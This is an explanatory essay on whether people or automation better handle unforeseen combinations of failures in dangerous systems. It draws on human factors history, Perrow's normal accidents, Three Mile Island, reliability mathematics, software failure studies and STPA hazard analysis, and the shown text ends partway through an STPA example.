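# Can people handle unforeseen combinations of failures better than machines?

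## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Airliners, power grids, chemical plants and large computer services sometimes fail because several faults occur at once, in a combination none of their designers thought of. One argument is that such systems need a person in charge, because a person can improvise but a machine can do only what somebody anticipated and built into it. This argument dates back to the early 1950s and comes from human factors research, which draws on psychology and engineering to study how people work with machines. It comes up whenever engineers decide how much of a dangerous job to automate.

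### The vocabulary, in one small plant

In an imaginary chemical plant, a reaction in a tank gives off heat, and a pump pushes cooling water through a jacket around the tank. A *fault* is a defect in a part, such as a worn bearing in the pump. A fault becomes a *failure* when the part stops doing its job, for example when the bearing seizes and the water stops. The plant has a second pump for *redundancy*, meaning spare equipment for the same job. Its *automation* is a controller that reads a flow meter and starts the second pump when the flow drops. Its *operator* is a person in a control room who watches the readings and can work the pumps and valves by hand. In an airliner the operator is the pilot, and in a computer service it is the engineer on call.

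Some failures of this plant are rare but foreseen. The designers know that losing power would stop both pumps at once, so they install a diesel generator and write a page of instructions for a power cut, though an operator may never need them.

Now suppose that a technician cleaning a filter leaves a valve half shut downstream of both pumps, and that the flow meter sticks at its normal reading the same week. Neither fault matters much alone. A working meter would show the reduced flow, and the controller would start the second pump. A stuck meter would do no harm while the valve was open and the first pump was running. Together the faults are dangerous, because the meter shows normal flow, so the controller leaves the second pump off and the tank heats up. No instruction covers a rising temperature with a normal flow reading.

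This is a *novel failure combination*, meaning two or more faults, or a fault and an unusual condition, that occur together in a way no design, procedure or training covered. It puts the plant in an *unforeseen state*, one the designers did not consider when they wrote the automation or the procedures. Whether a combination is novel has little to do with how rare it is. Somebody prepared for the power cut, even though it may well be the rarer of the two events.

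### From Fitts to Cook

The usual starting point is a report on American air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked which jobs a future control system should give to people and which to machines. They drew up eleven comparisons, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
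|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
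| Exercising judgement | |

The main argument is in the entry on improvising. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine's flexibility is "fixed by the amount that was built into it". A machine will try only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for, while a person may try many different ones on the same problem. An experienced controller facing an unprecedented emergency can still draw on similar cases, including some they have only heard about.

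Fitts and colleagues had less evidence for this claim than the list's later fame suggests, and they admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. Their example of people outlasting machines came from telephone exchanges. Automatic exchanges had broken down completely under the load of calls in disasters, and people who knew the business thought human operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues called any general rule drawn from this example "highly problematical".

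They also distrusted having automation do the work while a person waits to take over, which is the arrangement people now use the list to defend. They thought people were poor monitors who get bored and sometimes fall asleep. They also pointed out that a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without already understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. Their working principle was that machines should monitor people, for instance through equipment that prevents anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

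Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who worked on nuclear plants, put more weight on the limits of designers. His *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (1969) says that the designer of an automatic plant cannot foresee and analyse every relevant condition, and so must rely on an intelligent operator to identify and correct abnormal behaviour. As in the cooling example, Rasmussen's operator can follow written instructions if the designer has foreseen the abnormal condition, but otherwise must predict from a detailed physical understanding of the plant how it will respond to each possible countermeasure. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, a history of this work published by Technology's Stories, adds that extra equipment for a very rare fault may not be worth its price even when somebody has thought of the fault.

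To see how operators coped, Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear facilities, reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants for radioactive material and five in the shielded rooms where workers handle such material remotely. Most began during non-routine work such as repairs, experiments or first start-up. Wrong actions by people set off roughly three quarters of the accidents. Simple slips mattered in only about three accidents, presumably because designers had already allowed for them. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in.

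That finding counts against the claim, because operators failed at working out an unfamiliar situation, which is the job Rasmussen wanted them for. But a collection of accidents is a biased sample, since it leaves out the cases where an operator worked out the situation in time to prevent an accident. Rasmussen concluded that designers should give operators better displays rather than remove the operators.

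Interest widened after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) recounts how the accident brought engineers, psychologists, social scientists and regulators together to discuss how people contribute to disasters. The most quoted statement of the claim dates from these years. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them. Written procedures cannot cover all the possibilities either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

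Bainbridge meant this as a criticism of how engineers automate, not as praise of the operator. The leftover tasks go to people whether or not people are good at them, and Bainbridge also argued that operators lose skill without practice. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

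Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, called the operator the designer's "representative on site", who completes the design for the particular situation that has come up. They concluded that the operator needs to know the reasons behind the design, for example why a safety interlock blocks a certain valve, before deciding to override the interlock. In practice, operators seldom had this information. Sometimes it was recorded only in the minutes of old project meetings, and the engineer who knew it had moved to another job. Like Bainbridge, Rasmussen and Goodstein left some emergencies to automation, because the time was too short or the consequences too serious.

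By 1990 the emphasis had moved to combinations of failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued that the structure of some systems produces them. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist Reason (1990) described recent disasters as the result of many causes combining, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Many of these causes were errors that people had made long before, like the half-shut valve. Reason developed the idea in *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, where he wrote that computer-run plants still keep people mainly to handle emergencies the design doesn't cover.

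Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, wrote *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a short treatise of eighteen points. He argued that complex systems always contain several flaws, and that they keep running because of their redundancy and because people make them run. In his account, built-in defences block most sequences of failures, and practitioners (his word for nurses, pilots, operators and others who do the work) block most of the rest. He called practitioners the adaptable element of the system.

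Cook treats adapting as part of everyday work, whereas earlier writers had mostly seen the operator as someone needed in emergencies. This makes the claim broader and harder to check. Cook gave no counts of how many failures practitioners stop, and conceded that they often adapt by choosing a well-rehearsed routine and only sometimes invent something new. Evidence that people keep systems running every day therefore does not show that they can handle a combination of failures they have never met.

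### Three claims and a condition

The argument makes three claims that evidence can test separately:

1. Designers cannot foresee every combination of faults.
2. People can work out a response to a combination they have never met.
3. Machines cannot.

The conclusion, "keep a person in charge", depends on all three premises. If designers could list every combination, they would have written an instruction for a rising temperature with normal flow, and the controller could carry it out as well as the operator. If people could not work out unfamiliar combinations, the operator in the cooling example would see two readings that make no sense together and either do nothing or do something harmful. If machines could work them out too, the plant's owner would have to compare their success rate with the operator's.

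A machine may be able to respond safely to a failure it cannot diagnose. A controller with no means of discovering the half-shut valve may still be able to cut off the supply of chemicals whenever the tank passes a certain temperature, whatever the cause. This puts the plant in a *fallback state*, a simple, safer condition that a machine can bring about without knowing what is wrong. The argument therefore requires both that machines cannot diagnose a novel combination and that they lack a safe response that needs no diagnosis. Bainbridge saw that whether they have such a response depends on the system: automatic shutdown is the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to stay under control until it lands.

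The three claims also leave out the condition that the person must be ready in time. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm five minutes before a tank bursts does not have that time.

Suppose, for illustration, that operators find the right action in eight out of ten unforeseen states when they have enough time, but have enough time in only half of them. They then save the plant in four cases out of ten. A crude automatic shutdown that works in five out of ten would do better, even though only people can improvise. A full comparison would also count against the operators the accidents that people start, which were most of the accidents in Rasmussen's 29 cases.

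### Who relies on the claim, and who disputes it

Researchers who design workplaces still build on the claim. Naikar and Elix, of Australia's defence research organisation, wrote in *Integrated System Design* (2016) that unanticipated events pose the greatest threat to systems such as hospitals, nuclear plants and warships. Designers cannot supply ready-made solutions and workers cannot recall any from experience, so workers must respond creatively and, in a phrase that goes back to Rasmussen and Goodstein, finish the design. Because workers have to do this under time pressure, with conflicting goals and the knowledge that a mistake may be disastrous, Naikar and Elix wanted technology, training and team structure to support them. The same reasoning appears in the dispute over whether airliners could fly with one pilot.

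The Fitts list also remains in use. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends it as a good approximation of how engineers divide work, and cites a 1997 review in which it was still the most widely used method of doing so. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) returns to it for an experiment on how a person and a robot should share a physical task.

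Its critics come from the same field. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. When engineers automate part of a job, they change what the remaining person sees, practises and has to decide, so the list no longer quite describes the person who is supposed to improvise. If that is right, studies of operators who run a plant by hand cannot settle the claim for operators who supervise automation.

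Fitts too came to doubt the claim about machines. De Winter and Dodou report that in 1962 he called the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs some function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it as well or better, so the lack of such a device shows only how little psychologists know. The 1951 report had compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou still left improvisation to the human operator, but they pointed to computers that learned general rules from examples, an ability the list had reserved for people. AI agents that choose their own diagnostic steps and try out repairs came later.

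## Why can designers not list the combinations in advance?

Designers cannot list the combinations in advance partly because there are too many. A system of 1,000 parts has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of parts and 166,167,000 sets of three. An engineer who spent one minute on each combination would need about four working years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 for the sets of three. An airliner or a power grid has far more than 1,000 parts.

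Now suppose that each part is out of action one thousandth of the time, independently of the others. Any pair the engineer cares to name is down together one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year, which makes it tempting to ignore. But the chance that *some* two parts are down is much larger. On average 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 part is down at any moment. When many independent parts each have a small chance of being down, the number down at once closely follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the probability that exactly k parts are down is

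P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 1, the probability that no part is down is e^(−1), or about 0.368, and the probability that exactly one is down is the same. Two or more parts are therefore down about 26% of the time (1 − 0.368 − 0.368 = 0.264), and three or more about 8%.

Most of these coincidences do no harm. If only one pair in 10,000 is dangerous, about 50 of the half a million pairs are dangerous. Together they threaten the system for roughly 26 minutes a year, and the designers have to find those 50 among all the rest.

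A computer can run through half a million pairs in seconds if it has a correct model of how each part affects the others, so the number of pairs alone doesn't prove that designers can't list them. Getting that model right is harder. The count also treats every part as either working or broken, although the valve in the cooling example was half shut, and it leaves out unusual conditions such as a flood or a repair in progress.

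### Failures that share a cause

The figure of one in a million depended on the parts failing independently. Designers make the same assumption when they install a spare, and it is often wrong. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several parts that were meant to fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide such a cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is the shared feature that exposes all the parts to the root cause. For example, two pressure sensors may read from the same pipe connection, so dirt in it can disable both. The coupling factor can also be shared software, a shared room, or the same technician calibrating both sensors wrongly.

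The usual way to put a number on this is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of one channel (one complete copy of the equipment) into a private part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. Take two channels, each down one thousandth of the time, with β at 10%. The probability that both are down is approximately

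(0.9 × 0.001)² + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00000081 + 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. Independence would have given 1 in 1,000,000, so the pair is about a hundred times less reliable than it looked. Nearly all of the total comes from the shared term. Adding a third channel would barely change it, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. That is pessimistic for larger groups, since a real shared cause sometimes leaves one channel working.

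Ten per cent is at the high end of the normal range. A 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves and other devices that carry out a safety action. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores behind these values are unexplained and look arbitrary.

Engineers can individually model shared causes they have identified, such as a common power supply, and they use β for the rest. β lets them allow for unforeseen causes in a probability calculation, but nobody can write an operating instruction for a shared cause that hasn't been identified.

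Shared causes of failure can become rarer with experience. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.8 common-cause events a year at American nuclear plants in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Complete failures, in which a whole redundant group failed, fell from 5 a year to one every two years. Presumably the plants found and removed many of the causes. But these are failures of similar parts doing the same job, such as a set of pumps, so we can infer little from the trend about combinations of different faults, such as a half-shut valve and a stuck meter.

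The decline has also made the remaining risk harder to estimate, because there are fewer events to learn from. And plants are adopting digital controls, where one failure may affect several components in different systems. Ma and colleagues reported in July 2026 that work on estimating those risks was still under way.

### What analysts put into the model

Engineers have two standard methods for finding dangerous faults on paper. One, *failure-mode and effects analysis*, starts from the parts and takes them one at a time. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, traces what each failure would do to the whole system, rates how serious that is, and notes what would detect the failure or make up for it. If the result is unacceptable, the designers change something.

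For the cooling plant, the valve's entry might read, "Left half shut. Flow drops, meter shows it, controller starts second pump." The meter's might read, "Sticks at normal reading. No effect while flow is normal." Both entries look acceptable, but the dangerous combination of a half-shut valve and a stuck meter has no entry. Ericson (1999) describes the method as a bottom-up analysis that follows a single thread.

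A *fault tree* starts from the disaster. The analyst names one unwanted event, asks what would directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until reaching faults in individual parts. The analyst joins the causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. A simplified tree for the cooling plant has three lines:

- Tank overheats = flow drops AND second pump does not start.
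- Flow drops = first pump fails OR valve is half shut.
- Second pump does not start = meter sticks OR controller fails OR second pump fails.

Multiplying this out gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of faults that would overheat the tank. Engineers call each pair a *minimal cut set* because the two faults are enough together but not alone. If each fault is present one thousandth of the time and the faults are independent, the tank is at risk about six millionths of the time.

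One of the six pairs is the half-shut valve and the stuck meter. So a fault tree can reveal a combination that nobody had noticed, as long as the analyst has included both faults in it. An analyst who considered only a fully open or fully closed valve would miss this pair.

NASA relied mainly on failure-mode analysis until the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Its use of fault trees and probability calculations then began to grow, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). The handbook also cautions that a fault tree does not model every possible failure. Analysts must think of a disaster before they can draw a tree for it, and the tree then covers only the causes "assessed to be realistic by the analyst".

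Even a careful analyst can leave out a physical link. For example, water dripping from a pipe onto an electrical cabinet links two systems that are not connected on any drawing.

A list of combinations can also miss the timing of failures. In the cooling plant, the dangerous case is when the meter sticks before the technician moves the valve, because it keeps showing normal flow. If the valve moves first, the meter shows the drop and the controller starts the second pump before the meter sticks. An ordinary AND gate in a fault tree treats both sequences the same. Researchers have extended fault trees to handle order and delay, but an analyst still has to suspect that the order matters.

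Software makes matters worse, because it can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson argues that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. In one harmless case, rental cars disabled themselves if they moved while the engine was off, presumably to stop thieves from towing them. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's movement disabled them and nobody could drive them off at the port. A search for broken parts would have found nothing. Thomas, who extended Leveson's method, counts flawed requirements among the causes that fault trees overlook.

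Analysts can easily add a human error such as "operator fails to start the pump" to a fault tree. A deliberate action that seems sensible to an operator with misleading instruments is much harder to anticipate, because the analyst would have to work out what the operator would see and believe in a state that nobody has yet imagined.

### What testing can show

Running a system for a long time may reveal combinations that analysis on paper misses, but a run without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After a thousand hours, that limit is three failures per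 thousand hours, which is too high for a flight computer.

Designers of life-critical systems often aim for about one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century, and would be carrying passengers before the rate had been demonstrated.

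Butler and Finelli considered ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their main example was a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. If the system barely met that standard, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't reduce the testing time enough to be practical. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one correction to less than 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the standard. Finding the last of those faults would take an expected 340,000 years at ten test inputs a second.

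A promising way to guard against software faults was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But separate teams can make the same mistakes, particularly in handling difficult inputs, which is the software counterpart of a common-cause failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

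Testers also cannot check independence to the necessary level. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though the true risk could be hundreds of times what the engineers had calculated.

Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers ran through ten inputs a second. But they thought few real-time systems were like this, and a flight-control system typically handles at least ten inputs a second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" reliability.

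These limits apply to people too. Nobody can put a flight crew through a billion hours of emergencies, so the fact that testing can't prove a machine safe is not in itself a reason to prefer a person.

Past incidents can at least give a rough idea of how often new combinations will occur. The *Good-Turing estimate* does this by counting the combinations that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a computer service's engineers have logged 1,000 incidents, and 60 of them involved a combination of faults that appears only once in the log. An incident chosen at random from the log then has a 6% chance of matching no other entry. The estimate is that the next incident has about the same chance of being a combination that isn't in the log.

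The engineers can't use this to predict what the new combination will be or how much damage it will do. The answer also depends on how finely they sort the incidents, and it assumes that the service isn't changing, which is rarely true of a computer service. Still, a log with many combinations that occurred only once is good evidence that more new ones will occur.

### Perrow's two properties

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow identified two structural properties that together make a system vulnerable to unexpected combinations of failures. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. *Tight coupling* means that the parts are linked with so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.

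*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, lists the signs of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, equipment sits close together, one part serves several purposes, feedback loops connect the subsystems, and operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex because trouble in one stage can appear somewhere else. In a tightly coupled system, the steps have a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and operators have only the spare equipment and alternative methods that the designers provided.

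Perrow considered a dam tightly coupled but not complex. Its failure may be impossible to stop once it starts, but is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures in such a system can combine in a way that is "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", in Perrow's words as quoted in a *Book Review* for an Ohio University course.

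Perrow called these events normal accidents because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. He thought most accidents, even in dangerous industries, were ordinary component failures that somebody could have prevented. He counted the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of *Challenger* among the preventable accidents.

Perrow also didn't think that putting a person in charge would solve the problem. Complexity requires operators on the spot who are free to act on what they find, but tight coupling requires fast, centralised control, and he doubted that an organisation could provide both. He wanted society to abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and slower. His critics have questioned how many normal accidents were unforeseeable.

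### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

Perrow developed the theory from the Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979. In the plant's second reactor, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, containing water with steam above it, kept the reactor water at the right pressure. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened. If that valve stuck open, operators could close a second valve, the block valve.

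The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reconstructed what happened. The times below are counted from when the feedwater pumps stopped, just after 4 a.m.

| Time | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 seconds | Feedwater stops. Reactor pressure rises, the relief valve opens, and control rods drop to stop the chain reaction. | Alarms begin. More than 100 sound within minutes. |
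| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open. | A light indicates that the power used to open the valve is off. Operators assume the valve has closed. |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block the water. | An operator sees that the pumps are running and misses two lights showing the closed valves. A maintenance tag covers one of them. |
| 2 minutes | Pressure drops sharply. Emergency injection pumps start automatically and add about 1,000 gallons a minute. | The water level in the pressuriser is rising. |
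| About 4½ minutes | Much less water enters the reactor. | An operator stops one injection pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute. |
| 5½ minutes | Reactor water starts to boil. Steam pushes water into the pressuriser. | The level rises further, and operators begin draining water from the reactor. |
| 8 minutes | Emergency feedwater reaches the steam generators. | An operator finds the closed valves and opens them. |
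| About 10 minutes | Escaped water collects at the bottom of the reactor building. | An alarm reports high water there. |
| 73–100 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake violently because they are pumping steam as well as water. | Operators shut the pumps down to protect them. |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops. | Operators close the block valve. |

The original fault involved a link between systems that appears on no drawing. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air system that worked the valves on the feedwater purifiers, and the valves closed. The same kind of leak had happened at least twice before.

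The relief valve's light correctly showed whether the valve had electrical power, but it didn't measure the valve's position. The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. The operators therefore judged the level from the pressuriser. This worked as long as there was no steam elsewhere in the system, but boiling in the reactor was now raising the pressuriser reading while the reactor was losing water.

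Given that reading, cutting the injection made sense. The operators had learned in training never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill with water right up through the pressuriser's steam space, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, told the commission that the rising level had convinced him too much water was going in.

Other evidence pointed to a leak. The pressure was falling, and the pipe leading away from the relief valve reached 285°F. Under one of the plant's procedures, 200°F was a sign of an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to readings around 200°F. They also knew that the relief valve had just opened, and thought the pipe was still cooling down. They could explain each clue in a way that fitted what they already believed. George Kunder, a technical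 superintendent who arrived about 45 minutes into the accident, said he had never seen the pressuriser level so high while the pressure was low.

Accounts differ on who solved the problem. Perrow credits a new arrival's insight. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing the block valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had asked about the same valve on a conference call shortly after six. Even after closing the valve, the operators took almost another hour to restart the strong flow of injection water. About half the core melted, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, though the NRC found no detectable effects on anyone's health.

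Three Mile Island is mixed evidence for keeping a person in charge. Although the automatic injection system had no information about the stuck valve, it responded correctly to low pressure, and the accident would have been minor if the operators had left it running. They overrode it because they had misdiagnosed the problem. But the automation was not designed to close the block valve, and people eventually stopped the leak by closing it.

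The Three Mile Island accident is also a less clear-cut example of a combination nobody could foresee. According to Perrow, four failures combined, three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. He wrote that the designers had not imagined that steam in the reactor could produce misleading readings. But the commission found that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had studied an earlier, very similar incident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the accident, he urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent none.

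Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause. The commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on warnings, and concluded that these deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". Perrow also thought an accident was inevitable, but he believed it would have happened sooner or later even if everyone had tried much harder.

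## How many of these surprises could have been foreseen?

One way to judge whether designers could have foreseen accidents like Three Mile Island is to collect many failures and count how many separate conditions each one needed. If most needed only two or three, designers could have found many of them by testing small combinations of conditions. Researchers have mostly done this for software failures, because they can often recreate them on demand.

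### Counting the conditions

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system that was still being developed to store and analyse scientific data. For each report, they counted the conditions that had to hold at once to trigger the failure. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions.

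Earlier studies found that testers could have caught 97% of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls by trying every pair of settings. The most complicated of those failures needed four conditions to occur together. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of these collections needed more than six conditions.

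This matters because one test can cover many combinations. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many to try. But it has only 190 pairs of inputs, each with 100 possible pairs of values, which makes 19,000 pairs of values. Each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 of them. Covering them all therefore takes at least 19,000 / 190 = 100 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that needed 180. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 10,000 tests and realistically about 20,000, which is feasible if a computer generates them. Engineers call this approach *combinatorial testing*.

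Testing every combination of three conditions found roughly 90% of the bugs in each of four studies, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. Testing only pairs of conditions can find far fewer. It found only about half the bugs in the planning engine and interfaces of NASA's Remote Agent, a program that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help.

Later data agree with the 2004 result but are not very independent of it. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, from NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, lists studies in which no failure needed more than four to six conditions, and calls the evidence "not conclusive". Kuhn co-wrote most of these studies, and one used errors that the researchers had planted. The medical sample may also make failures look simpler than they are, because only 109 of 342 software recalls had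 enough detail to analyse, and complicated failures are presumably more likely to leave unclear records.

A failure that needs few conditions can still come as a surprise, because testers can combine only the inputs and values they have thought of. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than its predecessor's. Kuhn and colleagues also warned that testing combinations may work less well where the order of events matters.

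Testing many pairs at once works for settings, but it doesn't carry over easily to broken parts. In principle, 14 tests can cover every pair of states for 1,000 parts that either work or don't. But a typical test would have hundreds of parts broken at once, so the system would fail nearly every time and nobody would learn which pair was dangerous.

### Failures in large data systems

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied software closer to the complex systems in Perrow's theory. They looked at five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010 and reproduced 73 of them.

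Half the failures needed exactly two events, such as starting a service or writing a file, and 90% needed three or fewer. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, although they had typically appeared on large clusters. But the order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. In one case, a user uploaded a block of data, the user added to it, and then somebody started another machine. The system then failed to make a backup copy of the block. All three events are routine, but testers had no obvious reason to try them in that order on the same block.

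The results are more encouraging for the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off all or most users or lost their data. In 92% of these, the software had detected a smaller error and then handled it wrongly. Some of the mistakes were trivial, such as when a programmer left only a log message and a note to finish the error-handling code later, which took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple testing of the error-handling code could have revealed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. A tester could have forced an error to occur and watched what the program did next, without having to predict what would cause the error.

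In another 34%, which were harder to foresee, the developers had not anticipated some situation in which the error could arise. For example, one machine with faulty memory misread almost every block of data it fetched and reported those blocks as corrupted. The coordinating server accepted the reports without checking and marked good data as unrecoverable for everyone.

The 58% is a judgement the researchers made after the failures, when they knew which code to look at. More convincingly, they also wrote a program to search for three kinds of trivial mistake and ran it on nine systems, without waiting for a failure to reveal the faults. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these 500 problems.

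The sample consists of confirmed software bugs, so it leaves out most configuration mistakes and provides little evidence about mechanical equipment or human operators. It also leaves out the bugs that testing had already removed, which were probably easier to find.

### Preventing accidents without listing their causes

Engineers can apply the same idea to physical systems by guarding against a kind of accident whatever sets it off. Dulac, Marais and Leveson make this their main reply to Perrow in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They accept that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, and that designers usually cannot predict every accident scenario. But they think Perrow concluded too quickly that accidents were inevitable, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy.

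Redundancy adds complexity, and a safety device can cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard or loosen the coupling. The owner of the cooling plant might switch to a reaction that gives off less heat, or run it slowly enough that an operator has an hour to respond instead of five minutes. Neither change requires anyone to foresee the half-shut valve and the stuck meter. Where a hazard remains, designers can limit the damage. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting everything that might sink the ship.

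I think this reply refutes the claim that designers must list combinations of failures to prevent them, but it's a weaker objection to Perrow than it looks.

Perrow also wanted society to make dangerous systems simpler and slower, and the two sides differ mainly over how often that is practical. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they don't count cases. They also acknowledge that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more, and more efficiently.

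Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is a way to look for such protections systematically. The analyst starts from what must never happen and works back to the commands that could let it happen. For the cooling plant, the four steps might go like this:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is an explosion that injures people, and the hazard is an overheated tank. This gives a safety constraint: the tank must always get enough cooling for the heat it produces.
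2. **Draw who controls what, and what information comes back.** The controller starts the second pump and reads the flow meter. The operator works the pumps and valves and sees both flow and temperature. The technician moves valves during maintenance.
3. **Ask how each command could be unsafe.** A command may be missing when the plant needs it, or present when it does harm. It may also come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. "Start the second pump" is unsafe if it never comes while the tank is overheating, or if it comes while somebody is repairing the pump.
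4. **Ask why that would happen.** Every controller, human or automatic, relies on a *process model*, meaning its picture of the system's current state. This controller will leave the pump off whenever its picture is "flow normal". The picture may be wrong because the meter has stuck. Or it may be right, but a hotter batch needs more than the normal flow.

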